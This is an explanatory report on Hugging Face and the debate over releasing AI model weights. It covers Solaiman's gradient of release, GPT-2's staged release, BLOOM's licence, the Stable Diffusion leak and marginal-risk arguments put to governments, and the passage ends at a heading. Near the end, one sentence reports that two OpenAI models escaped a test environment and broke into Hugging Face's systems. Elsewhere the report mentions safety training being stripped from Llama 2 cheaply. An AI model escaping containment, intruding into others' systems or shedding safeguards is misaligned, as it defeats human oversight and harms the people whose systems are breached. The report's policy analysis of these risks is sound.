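# Hugging Face and the Gradient of AI Release: Openness and Safety

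## What is Hugging Face, and what is the argument over releasing AI models about?

Hugging Face is a company with offices in the United States and France that runs the Hub, the most widely used platform for sharing AI models. Developers upload models to the Hub, and other people download, run and change them. Many of the best-known AI companies instead keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. AI researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which practice is safer, and for which models. Hugging Face's staff have taken a large part in that argument through research papers on how to release models and testimony to governments.

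### The company and its business

Riley (2026), in *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation*, dates the company to 2016, when Clement (Clem) Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf started it in New York. Their first product was a chatbot. The Hub, which came later, holds models, the datasets from which developers train them, and small applications called Spaces that let a visitor try a model in a web browser. Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy the company, gave the latest figures for its size. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. (Riley, writing eleven days earlier, put the datasets at more than 1 million, so that figure is shakier than the others.)

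Hugging Face charges for services built around the sharing. Its *Billing* page lists subscriptions for organisations that want security features and control over who sees what, a cheaper plan for individuals, extra private storage, and computing power billed by use. *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026) names cloud services for AI teams, including private versions of the Hub, as the main source of income. Annualised revenue was about $150 million in September 2026, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the company had raised $395 million from investors since its founding.

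Hugging Face gains when developers choose openness. A model published on the Hub brings visitors, some of whom become paying customers, while a model that stays on its developer's own servers mostly does not. The company's staff warn about the power of large technology companies, yet Riley lists Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM among the backers of its 2023 funding round. These facts don't make the company's arguments wrong, but they are reasons to want evidence from outside the company.

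Four people at Hugging Face recur in the debate. Delangue, the chief executive, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023, according to Hugging Face's list of its policy papers. Irene Solaiman, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the paper that describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. As of March 2026, her Wikipedia entry, *Irene Solaiman*, listed her as Chief Policy Officer. Margaret Mitchell works on the ethics of machine learning and is a researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Margaret Mitchell* profile. TIME reports that she previously co-led Google's AI ethics team for three years. Yacine Jernite studies how developers collect, document and govern training data, and is Head of Machine Learning and Society, according to Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite* page.

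### What a download gives that a hosted model does not

A language model is a very large calculation that takes a stretch of text and works out how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the predictions fit the training text well. The finished weights hold most of the value of the data and computing time that the developer paid for. BLOOM, a model from 2022, has 176 billion weights, which make a file of about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has that file and the comparatively short program that runs it has the model.

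With a hosted model, the model file stays with the provider. Users type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and only the answers come back. This gives the provider a good deal of control, which Hugging Face described in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for comments on models with widely available weights. The provider can monitor requests, limit how many a user makes, intervene in the output and block people who break the rules. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), within limits the provider sets.

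Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without relying on the provider. A hospital can use the model on patient records without sending them to another company. A researcher can examine the model's internal calculations and repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same version, which may be impossible with a hosted model that the provider keeps updating. A developer can fine-tune the model for a language that its makers neglected. Users can also weaken or remove the model's safeguards. A content filter is often a separate program, which they can leave out. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, so further training can erode it. Solaiman (2023) says in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that downloadable models support more robust research, but are hard to track for misuse and make it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls.

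A 352-gigabyte file will not fit in the memory of an ordinary home computer, and Solaiman counts this hardware limit as a real barrier to access. The barrier is more about money than permission, since anyone can rent a large enough machine, including from Hugging Face, and smaller models don't need one.

Publishers also cannot take back model weights once they have released them. Hugging Face can delete a model from the Hub, attach a warning to it, or gate it so that only approved users can download it. In its comments to the NTIA, the company argued that such steps can drastically reduce a model's availability. This is true of new downloads from the Hub, but the steps don't affect copies that people already have. Anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere, including on peer-to-peer networks, where users download files from one another and there is no central server to shut down. Hugging Face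 conceded that updating or removing models shared this way often depends on reaching users by other means.

The company replied that a provider can delete a hosted model but may put it off if the model is built into a popular product, because deletion would be expensive. This is a fair point about incentives, and it means a closed model will not necessarily be withdrawn promptly when something goes wrong. But a court or a regulator can force a reluctant provider to delete a hosted model, while neither can reach every copy of a published file.

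People use "open" for two different things. Hugging Face defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are widely available, whether or not the rest of the system is. Solaiman calls a system fully open only when every component is public, including the training data, code and documentation as well as the weights. Releasing the weights without the data brings most of the risk of openness but allows only part of the scrutiny. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and can usually do without the rest, but someone investigating why it behaves badly towards some group of people, or whether its makers trained it on private records, needs the data.

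### The two fears

The case for openness starts from a fear that a few companies will hold too much power. Training a leading model takes data, computing power and a commercial organisation to sell the result, and few companies have all three. Those companies then decide how the model answers, what it refuses, who may use it and at what price. Solaiman adds that outsiders can contribute only in ways that suit the company, and that firms clustered in Western countries end up exporting their cultural values to everybody else. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) went further and compared the design choices in a widely used technology to regulations made without consulting the people who have to live under them. In its strongest form, the argument is that if AI comes to mediate how people work, learn and get their news, a handful of firms that answer mainly to their owners will make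 rules for everyone, and outsiders will have no independent way to check what those firms say about their own products.

The case for caution rests on what people might do with a model. Solaiman names deepfakes, disinformation and illegal imagery, and expects the range of possible harms to widen as models get better at tasks such as writing code. The strongest form of the argument is that published weights reach everybody, including the few who would use them to do serious damage, and the developer cannot identify those people beforehand, watch what they do or stop them afterwards. The developer also cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas a model withheld needlessly can still be published later.

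A case from July 2026 offers some indirect support for the second fear. Senator Maggie Hassan, the leading Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about sexual deepfakes (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She cited a test by the watchdog group AI Forensics, reported by *WIRED*, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. The harm is plain, and it required no skill from the user. But a Space runs on a server, and Hugging Face can take it down, so the test exposed a failure to police hosted applications. The problem specific to open weights arises if the model behind such an application can be downloaded and people keep running it at home after the Space is removed.

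The argument is hard because nobody controls published weights, and this produces both the benefit and the danger of releasing them. Compromises that reduce the danger therefore tend to give up some of the benefit. Gating, for example, keeps out some bad actors, but as Solaiman observes, the organisation that does the gating still makes the critical decisions, which was the first fear. Keeping a model on a server doesn't make it safe either, since attackers have exploited models to which they could only send questions. Waiting to release a model may also be harder to reverse than it first appears, if a few companies use the time to make themselves indispensable. So a good deal depends on how dangerous a particular model is and how quickly power is concentrating, and general principles can't settle either question.

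### BLOOM and its licence

Hugging Face could cite a model of its own, BLOOM. It came out of BigScience, a research collaboration that the company and French language-technology researchers began after winning a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Le Scao and colleagues report that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released. Participants split into 30 working groups, on subjects including the dataset, the model's design, evaluation and the law outside the United States, and worked under an ethical charter they had drawn up together. Mitchell, Jernite and Solaiman are among the paper's authors.

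The organisers wanted to train on more than English, the main language in most large language models' training data at the time. The BigScience groups assembled 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. By their own account, only one non-corporate group outside China, EleutherAI, had been developing large language models before them. BLOOM is decent evidence that a public collaboration could build a model comparable in scale to companies' models at the time while documenting the process. It is weaker evidence that openness alone spreads power, because the project depended on a state's supercomputer. A volunteer without similar access could download and adapt BLOOM but could not have trained it.

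Solaiman gives BLOOM as an example of a fully open system, but it fits the definition imperfectly. By that definition, nobody can gate a fully open system, yet Hugging Face's comments to the NTIA cited the access form for BigScience's training corpus as an example of gating. The weights also came under a licence with conditions. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, Jernite, posting as yjernite, explained the licence as an attempt to combine openness and transparency with responsibility.

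The final BigScience (2022) license lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, under a perpetual, irrevocable copyright grant. In return, users accept thirteen prohibitions. Several concern obvious abuse, such as exploiting minors, harassing people, or spreading verifiable falsehoods to hurt someone. Others restrict ordinary professional work, barring users from having BLOOM give medical advice, make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or produce information for use in law enforcement or asylum cases. Users who publish its output must say that a machine wrote it, a clause that at least one user objected to on the feedback page. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the same prohibitions, which also cover models trained to imitate BLOOM.

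These restrictions are hard to enforce. Suppose fraudsters download BLOOM and use it to pose as bank staff, which the clause against impersonation forbids. Someone would first have to notice that the messages came from BLOOM, and its makers cannot see how it is used on private machines. Someone would then have to identify the fraudsters and sue them in a court with jurisdiction. The licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a loose group spread across dozens of countries, and it is unclear which of them would bring the case or pay for it. Even a successful lawsuit would not remove the model from the fraudsters' computers. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the weights are only a file of numbers, and BigScience has no way to access them on someone else's computer.

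The people who wrote these licences knew this. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post introducing a nearly identical licence for use with other models, leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever releases the model and warns that the restrictions alone may not prevent misuse. It also defends them as a deterrent, because enforcement is always possible. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the same weakness in a sister licence, whose licensor may struggle to control what happens outside its own infrastructure. Deterrence probably works on companies and universities, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, and it may stop a hospital from building a careless diagnostic tool, but it has much less effect on fraudsters. Even so, the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to run on a good home computer, adapted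 BLOOM's licence for their own release that same year.

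## What does the gradient of release describe, and can it guide a decision?

Solaiman's gradient is an ordered list of ways to release an AI system, from telling nobody that it exists to publishing every part. Four years before she wrote the paper, while at OpenAI, she led the difficult release of its language model GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months.

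### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI then published versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights in May, August and November. Larger models tend to write more reliably, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size before publishing the next.

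In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access, including Cornell, which studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute, which studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and this talk had declined by mid-May. This is weak evidence that the model was safe, because skilled criminals and governments don't plan on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. It is even weaker evidence that the staged release worked, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four versions in February.

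Staging the release of GPT-2 gained OpenAI time, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described as its purpose, but OpenAI didn't control how much, because other people could build similar models. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing the result, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the largest version would not stop a motivated person from reproducing it. They had also struggled to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for "principled decision-making frameworks", though it is doubtful that the gradient is one.

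### The six levels

Solaiman based the gradient on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. She classified each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download all of it.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can examine | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Everything |
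| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | The stages published so far | The timing and content of later stages |
| Hosted | Midjourney's image generator | Answers to prompts typed into a web page or chat app | The model, its filters and who may use it |
| API | GPT-3 | Answers in bulk, and sometimes the effects of fine-tuning | The same, including how many requests each user can send |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights, but not every other component | Which components to withhold, and who can download from the official source |
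| Fully open | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BLOOM | Every component | Future versions only |

At the closed end, the public sees selected samples at best. Some developers of image generators showed only animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could learn from the samples how the system depicted people. An API allows much more systematic testing, and outsiders used one to work out GPT-3 model sizes that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The difference between downloadable and fully open is subtler. Solaiman explained in an interview with Hendrix (*Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, 2023) that OPT-175B is not fully open because the exact datasets Meta used are hard to find.

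A developer can separately choose whether to gate hosted, API or downloadable access. It can keep enforcing a gate on its own servers, but once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't stop them from sharing it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked about a week after it began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable for this reason, but still considers them a worthwhile barrier.

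### Components, considerations and trends

The gradient concerns whole systems, and Solaiman sorts their parts into three groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query or adapt them. The second helps outsiders analyse risks, and includes the training data, test results and records of how the developer made its decisions. The third helps outsiders rebuild the model, and includes the training code, the settings and a detailed technical paper. The groups overlap, since replicating a model exactly also requires its training data.

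A developer can release some of these parts without the others, and a single line can't show every combination. For example, it could publish its training data and test results while keeping the weights on its own servers, and it isn't clear where on the gradient that release belongs.

Solaiman asks developers to weigh six considerations. The first two, concentration of power and malicious use, are fears that recur throughout the debate. The third is the danger that a system built by a narrow group of people will work badly for everyone else, and the fourth is who can audit the system and with how much access. The fifth is accountability, because it is unclear who should answer for harm. The sixth is the value judgement involved in blocking any content. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, for instance, mainly stopped sexual images and let through violence and gore. Solaiman doesn't say how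 much each consideration should count, so two developers could accept all six and end up at opposite ends of the gradient.

Her timeline shows that developers published most of their models until GPT-2, and more often closed or limited them afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion weights were generally towards the open end, while big companies tended to close their larger ones. GPT-2 may have set an example, but models were also becoming more valuable, and the timeline can't show how much of the change came from caution and how much from commercial interest. Size is a poorer guide to openness now. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, eleven days after it opened hosted access.

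### Stable Diffusion's leak

Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and that researchers could now apply for the weights, which Hugging Face would host. A public release was to follow soon. So the system was at two levels of the gradient at once, with hosted access for testers and gated downloads for researchers.

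Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, by Solaiman's count. Users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, reportedly obtained the model before its release and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August 2022. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) dates the official release to 22 August.

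Based on these dates, the leak gave abusers a head start of only about five days. More importantly, Stability AI lost the chance to change its mind. If the testers had found a serious problem on 18 August, the company could have cancelled the public release, but people could have kept using the leaked copies, which ran on ordinary gaming hardware. Even without a leak, the schedule would have left little time to study the model's social effects. Solaiman writes that substantial research of this kind generally takes weeks, months or even years.

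### Using the gradient to decide

Solaiman works for a company that gains from openness, but she doesn't recommend the open end of the gradient. She warns about the safeguards of downloaded models and writes that policymakers "must mandate safety where possible and technically feasible". She suggests that regulation could require documentation and audits for high-risk releases. She also told Hendrix that no single spot on the gradient is the safest. Her example was GPT-4chan, which a user had fine-tuned on posts from one of 4chan's most abusive boards. The model was not powerful, but Hugging Face took it down because of its output.

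This is sensible, but a developer with a finished model needs to know whether to publish it, and the gradient has no capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which the developer should withhold the weights. The developer has the same six options for a model that writes clumsy spam as for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Solaiman has some reason to distrust thresholds. She told Hendrix that the benchmarks researchers use to call a model powerful are arbitrary, and GPT-4chan shows that a weak model can be worth withholding. These are good reasons not to look only at capability, but they don't show that developers can do without a threshold, because some models may be too dangerous to publish however well they behave in other respects.

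Many companies have since written thresholds into their safety policies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these as if-then commitments: if tests find a given dangerous ability, the company adds specified safeguards or, in the most serious cases, doesn't release the model publicly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes release tiers for open weights that depend on demonstrated safety. Safety is hard to demonstrate, however. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer can therefore use a threshold to decide when to stop, but a result below it does little to guarantee that the model is safe.

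The gradient also leaves the decision with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes this and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* made a milder proposal, that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering report.

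Staged release doesn't fit well among the six levels. The others describe what outsiders have at a given moment, while staging describes how that changes over time. Stability AI's stages went from hosting to downloads. OpenAI's stages for GPT-2 were successively larger models, and the first was public from the start. Yet the gradient puts GPT-2 next to fully closed systems and treats it as less open than Midjourney, whose weights nobody outside could examine. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) treats staging as a matter of timing, with a developer moving from papers to an API and then to weights as it learns more about safety. This seems right, and it would leave the gradient with five levels and a separate set of dates.

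A developer can withdraw an API but cannot take back published weights. The gradient's most serious problem for safety is that it obscures this difference by making its levels look like equal steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional", and Zhang redraws the spectrum with a red break at the point where weights become public.

Solaiman's text describes this loss of control, so the problem is more in her diagram than in her understanding of the issue. But other people reuse the diagram. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses it to show that firms follow many different release strategies, and the diagram works well for that. To guide the choice of a strategy, it would also need to show the break.

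### Rating the risks level by level

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, tried to work out how much risk each level carries. Brammer drew on interviews, a survey and a working group of AI developers and researchers. Her version of the gradient leaves out release timing and adds the publication of a technical paper. It also splits APIs into those that only return answers (query) and those that reveal more about the model (modular), and separates gated from ungated downloads. The report rates six risks at each of the seven resulting levels:

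| Risk | Fully closed | Paper | Query API | Modular API | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Users or developers evading the rules | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Abilities the developer did not foresee | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
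| AI acting without human oversight | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Developers cutting corners to compete | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Zhang's break appears in three of the rows, where the rating jumps two or three grades once people can download the model. The rating for malicious use rises only one grade, which looks low because Brammer herself cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. That rating rises again between ungated downloads and full openness, which is also odd because an attacker who already has the weights gains little from the training data.

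The ratings are mostly expert judgement. Brammer says no known study had observed AI escaping human oversight in the way the report describes, and the rating for cutting corners assumes a winner-take-all market. The matrix also leaves out benefits, so it can't show whether a step towards openness is worth taking.

In the row on bias, the risk rating doesn't rise with openness. It is highest for query APIs, where a biased model can reach millions of people who can't inspect it. Downloadable models score lower, partly because fewer people have the resources to run them. This risk depends on how many people use a model, which the gradient doesn't measure.

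### Release and access

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, took up this gap. Release, in their terms, determines whether a component is available at all, and access determines whether a given person can actually use it. Jernite is among the authors, as is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a group known for its warnings about catastrophic risks. (A note in the paper says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with all of it.)

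*Beyond Release: Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems* divides access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers how easy the model is to operate, which depends on things like whether it has a chat window or an API and how much programming skill it requires. Utility covers whether the system meets a person's needs, such as support for their language, the ability to read images and room for long documents.

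The paper compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, with two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models differ most in the resources needed to use them. In early 2025, running Llama at its original precision and with its longest inputs took 12 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 took eight H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. Users of the closed models bought no hardware and paid $30 (GPT-4) or $15 (Claude) per million output tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek also sold hosted access to its model at $1.10 per million. A customer could have spent the $256,000 on about 230 billion tokens from DeepSeek instead, so owning the hardware made sense mainly for very heavy users or those who needed privacy and control.

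On the other two measures the models were more alike. People could reach all four through an API and a ready-made interface, though Llama's API came from third parties. DeepSeek v3 covered the most languages, and only the closed models accepted images. The comparison also marks all four "yes" for fine-tuning, but OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse a customer's training job, while nobody can stop a customer from fine-tuning the other two on their own machines.

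A hosted model that is easy to use can spread both benefit and harm further than weights that few people can run. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT to work on his plans. She attributed this to how easy ChatGPT is to use, even for people with no technical background, and contrasted it with Llama 3.1 405B, which many people could not afford to run. The same ease of use helps shopkeepers and students, but it also makes policing harder, because a provider that receives millions of requests a day has to block dangerous ones without making the product useless to everybody else.

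The example shows that hosting a model doesn't prevent misuse. It is weaker evidence about which kind of release is more dangerous, since it doesn't establish whether the attacker got anything from ChatGPT that he couldn't have found with a search engine. The provider of a hosted model can also close the account of someone who misuses it.

*Beyond Release* deals well with the objection that a position on the gradient reveals little about who will use a system. It also helps with timing, because access can change long after release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* takes a similar approach and recommends recording when a developer announces a model, opens hosted access and publishes the weights, and when particular users, such as a small hospital, can actually run it. But Solaiman and colleagues offer no capability threshold in *Beyond Release*, and they discuss capability only briefly, among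 the considerations outside access.

They don't resolve the problem of irreversibility either, and their distinction makes it look worse. The provider of a hosted model largely decides how easy it is to use. Once weights are public, access can widen without the developer's agreement as other companies offer the model through a simple web page, hardware improves, and developers train small models to imitate large ones. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model already had a version with 8 billion weights that ran on a personal computer. The $300,000 worth of chips was a real barrier in early 2025, but a developer who publishes weights has to consider everyone who could run them years later.

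## How does Hugging Face defend open models to governments?

Hugging Face lists 36 papers and statements that its staff prepared for American, European and British policymakers between June 2022 and March 2026, on subjects from copyright to the security of AI agents. Its main arguments for open models appear in Delangue's testimony to the House Science Committee in June 2023 and the company's comments to the NTIA in March 2024.

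Hugging Face asks governments to support openness with safeguards. Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, conceded that a fully open system can attract malicious actors. He proposed "ethical openness", which combines documentation, gated access and community moderation. The company similarly told the UK Parliament that release is a spectrum and that openness requires many types of safeguards.

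### Independent scrutiny

Delangue told the committee that openness gives universities, charities and policymakers the means to counterbalance big private companies, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comments to the NTIA explain how. Hugging Face gave four reasons why people who evaluate AI models need access to weights:

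- Some tests are impossible without them. To measure a model's energy use, a researcher has to run it on hardware they control. Tests for memorised private text or hidden biases can require the model's internal calculations, which APIs don't consistently reveal.
- New tests are much cheaper to develop on a model that the researcher can run locally. Hugging Face's staff developed tests for bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial systems.
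- Developers' priorities can differ from the public's, and their own evaluations may underplay a model's harms, often unintentionally.
- Results from an API are unreliable, because the provider can change the model or automatically rewrite users' prompts without saying so.

These are good reasons to give researchers deep access, but only some of them are reasons to give it to everybody. The conflict of interest, for example, is a reason to have independent testers, and a developer could give them access without publishing the weights. Another witness at the 2023 hearing, Rumman Chowdhury, had run a public contest at Twitter to find biases in its photo-cropping model. Outsiders discovered that a single dot on a picture could change the crop, and that the model tended to cut out people in camouflage. Her own team of PhDs hadn't thought of either. She recommended that the government support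 access for independent researchers and protect them from lawsuits. This would bring much of the benefit Delangue described even if companies kept their weights private.

Hugging Face itself described an intermediate option, in which researchers could examine every component of a model inside an isolated virtual machine but couldn't take the weights out. The company objected that this takes a lot of computing power and staff time. It also has the same weakness as gating, because somebody still has to choose who gets access.

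Open weights also let researchers directly examine only the models that companies choose to publish. Hugging Face answered that researchers can study open models substantially similar to the closed commercial ones. This sometimes works. The company cited research in which the same adversarial attacks worked on both open and closed models, so finding a weakness in one can reveal a weakness in the other. But attackers can also use open models to find attacks that may work on closed ones.

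### Training data and documentation

In Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a post on the EU's draft code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, Jernite argued that a model's risks typically depend much more on its training data and the setting in which people use it than on small gains in performance. The draft would have had developers give some of this information only to the EU's AI Office, but he wanted them to publish more of it.

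The third draft of the code dropped a requirement to tell companies that build on a model what its training data contained. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) responded by raising the problem of contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in the training data. Suppose a hospital tests a model on published medical questions and it gets 95% right. If those questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and the score is weak evidence of how it will handle a new patient. The hospital can't rule this out unless it knows what was in the data.

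Contamination is also a problem for open-weight models, since a developer can publish weights without the training data. Jernite's argument therefore supports disclosure rules for every developer more than it supports publishing weights. The comments to the NTIA acknowledged that intellectual property and the privacy of people in the data can limit disclosure.

Mitchell's work also emphasizes disclosure. Delangue credited her with pioneering model cards, documents that accompany a model and describe its intended uses, test results and limitations. By June 2023 the Hub had more than 250,000 of them. A company can publish a model card without releasing weights, so this kind of accountability depends on what a developer discloses. Delangue's testimony focused more on who can obtain and build on a model, and on the economic benefits of that access.

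### Marginal risk

Hugging Face's main reply to fears about misuse is that governments should look at marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what people could already do. Its comments to the NTIA accept that open weights can be riskier than an API when three conditions hold:

1. The attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways that the API doesn't allow.
2. Software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful.
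3. The provider's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them.

The last two conditions are about whether hosting a model helps prevent misuse. If a request for malware looks like a request for ordinary software, the provider can't block one without blocking the other. If a simple trick defeats the safeguards, an attacker can still misuse the hosted model.

The list is too demanding if all three conditions have to hold, as the wording implies. For example, even if a provider's filter reliably recognises and blocks instructions for a weapon, an attacker with the weights can run the model without the filter and may not need to fine-tune it. The list also leaves out the provider's power to close an account after its safeguards have failed.

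This example uses invented numbers to illustrate marginal risk. People make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model, and its safeguards stop 600. In 450 of those, the person switches to another tool and succeeds anyway, while the other 150 fail. If the weights had been public and all 1,000 attempts had succeeded, openness would have added 150 successes. Counting every attempt the safeguards stopped would overstate that increase as 600.

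The result depends heavily on the 450 blocked attempts that would still succeed with other tools. That number is hard to measure because people who misuse AI don't report which tool they would have used instead. The result also depends on how good the safeguards are. If they stopped 900 attempts and only 450 of those still succeeded with other tools, openness would add 450 successes. So as hosted models become safer, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds more risk, even though the published model is no more dangerous than before.

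When the other tools include older open models, each release makes the next one look less risky, because attackers already have something nearly as good. A series of releases could therefore add a great deal of risk even if each one adds very little by this measure.

Jung (2024) noted in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's submission, that the NTIA used this kind of analysis, weighing marginal benefits as well as risks. The AI Alliance urged NIST, the US standards agency, to adopt the same standard. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks in case that changed. This was a good result for Hugging Face, but it left room for restrictions on later, more capable models.

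### Rare catastrophes

Counting extra incidents can hide a small chance of something very bad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 150 extra successes are frauds costing $1,000 each, or $150,000 altogether. If publishing the weights also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, the expected cost of the attack is $1 million, nearly seven times the cost of the frauds. Analysts can include this in marginal risk by considering severity as well as the number of incidents, but they have to guess the probability. If it is one in a million, the attack's expected cost falls to $10,000, less than the cost of the frauds.

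Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, raised this kind of danger at the 2023 hearing. He said that researchers were only beginning to learn how people could use the largest models to develop cyber and biological weapons or to run mass disinformation campaigns. He recommended requiring some testing before anyone publishes such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. That may be true, but it doesn't address Matheny's point that a release can't be undone.

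Delangue and Matheny also disagreed about what to regulate. Delangue compared AI to software and wanted rules for specific uses in each industry. Matheny said that regulators may not know the dangerous uses of large general-purpose models in advance. Delangue's approach works well for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but much less well for an anonymous person with a downloaded model.

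Delangue's testimony to the committee suggests that Matheny's proposal might do less harm than the company feared. He said that businesses mostly use smaller, specialised models, and that a bank's chatbot doesn't need to discuss the meaning of life. A testing rule for only the largest models would not apply to most of these. It would still affect them somewhat, since developers use large open models to train small ones.

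The NTIA had asked whether open weights could create threats to public health. In its answer, Hugging Face discussed the cost of disinformation and said that states would probably build their own models, but it didn't discuss biological or chemical weapons. Elsewhere in the comments, it mentioned biosecurity once, as a field where openness and security can support each other. It also said that existing controls on information should apply in high-risk settings, and suggested that developers check whether their training data covers subjects such as nuclear devices. It named non-consensual intimate imagery as the most serious and pressing risk, and pointed out that the models used to make it are far smaller than those the proposed rules would cover. This is a strong objection to rules based only on size, but it doesn't address weapons.

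The company was more explicit in Europe. In December 2024, Jernite called chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks "a remote concern" and described loss of control over AI as speculative. In March 2025, Hugging Face objected to three of the four risks that the draft code required developers of the most capable models to assess: CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It accepted the fourth, cyberattacks, as concrete enough to measure. It argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to assess the other three properly, and that large companies could pay for assessments that looked adequate while small open developers faced an "impossible challenge".

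The point about small developers is fair, and the company proposed a compromise: moving the three risks to an optional list until the next review in two years. But it treats a lack of established evidence as a reason to wait before requiring assessments, and developers would keep publishing weights in the meantime. The study it quoted on biological risks found no immediate risk from the models of the time and called for more work on future ones, so it offers more reassurance about models already released than about the next ones. The company also likened loss of control to science fiction. That comparison became harder to defend in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

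The final code came out on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) and kept all four risks.

### Competition and the value of openness

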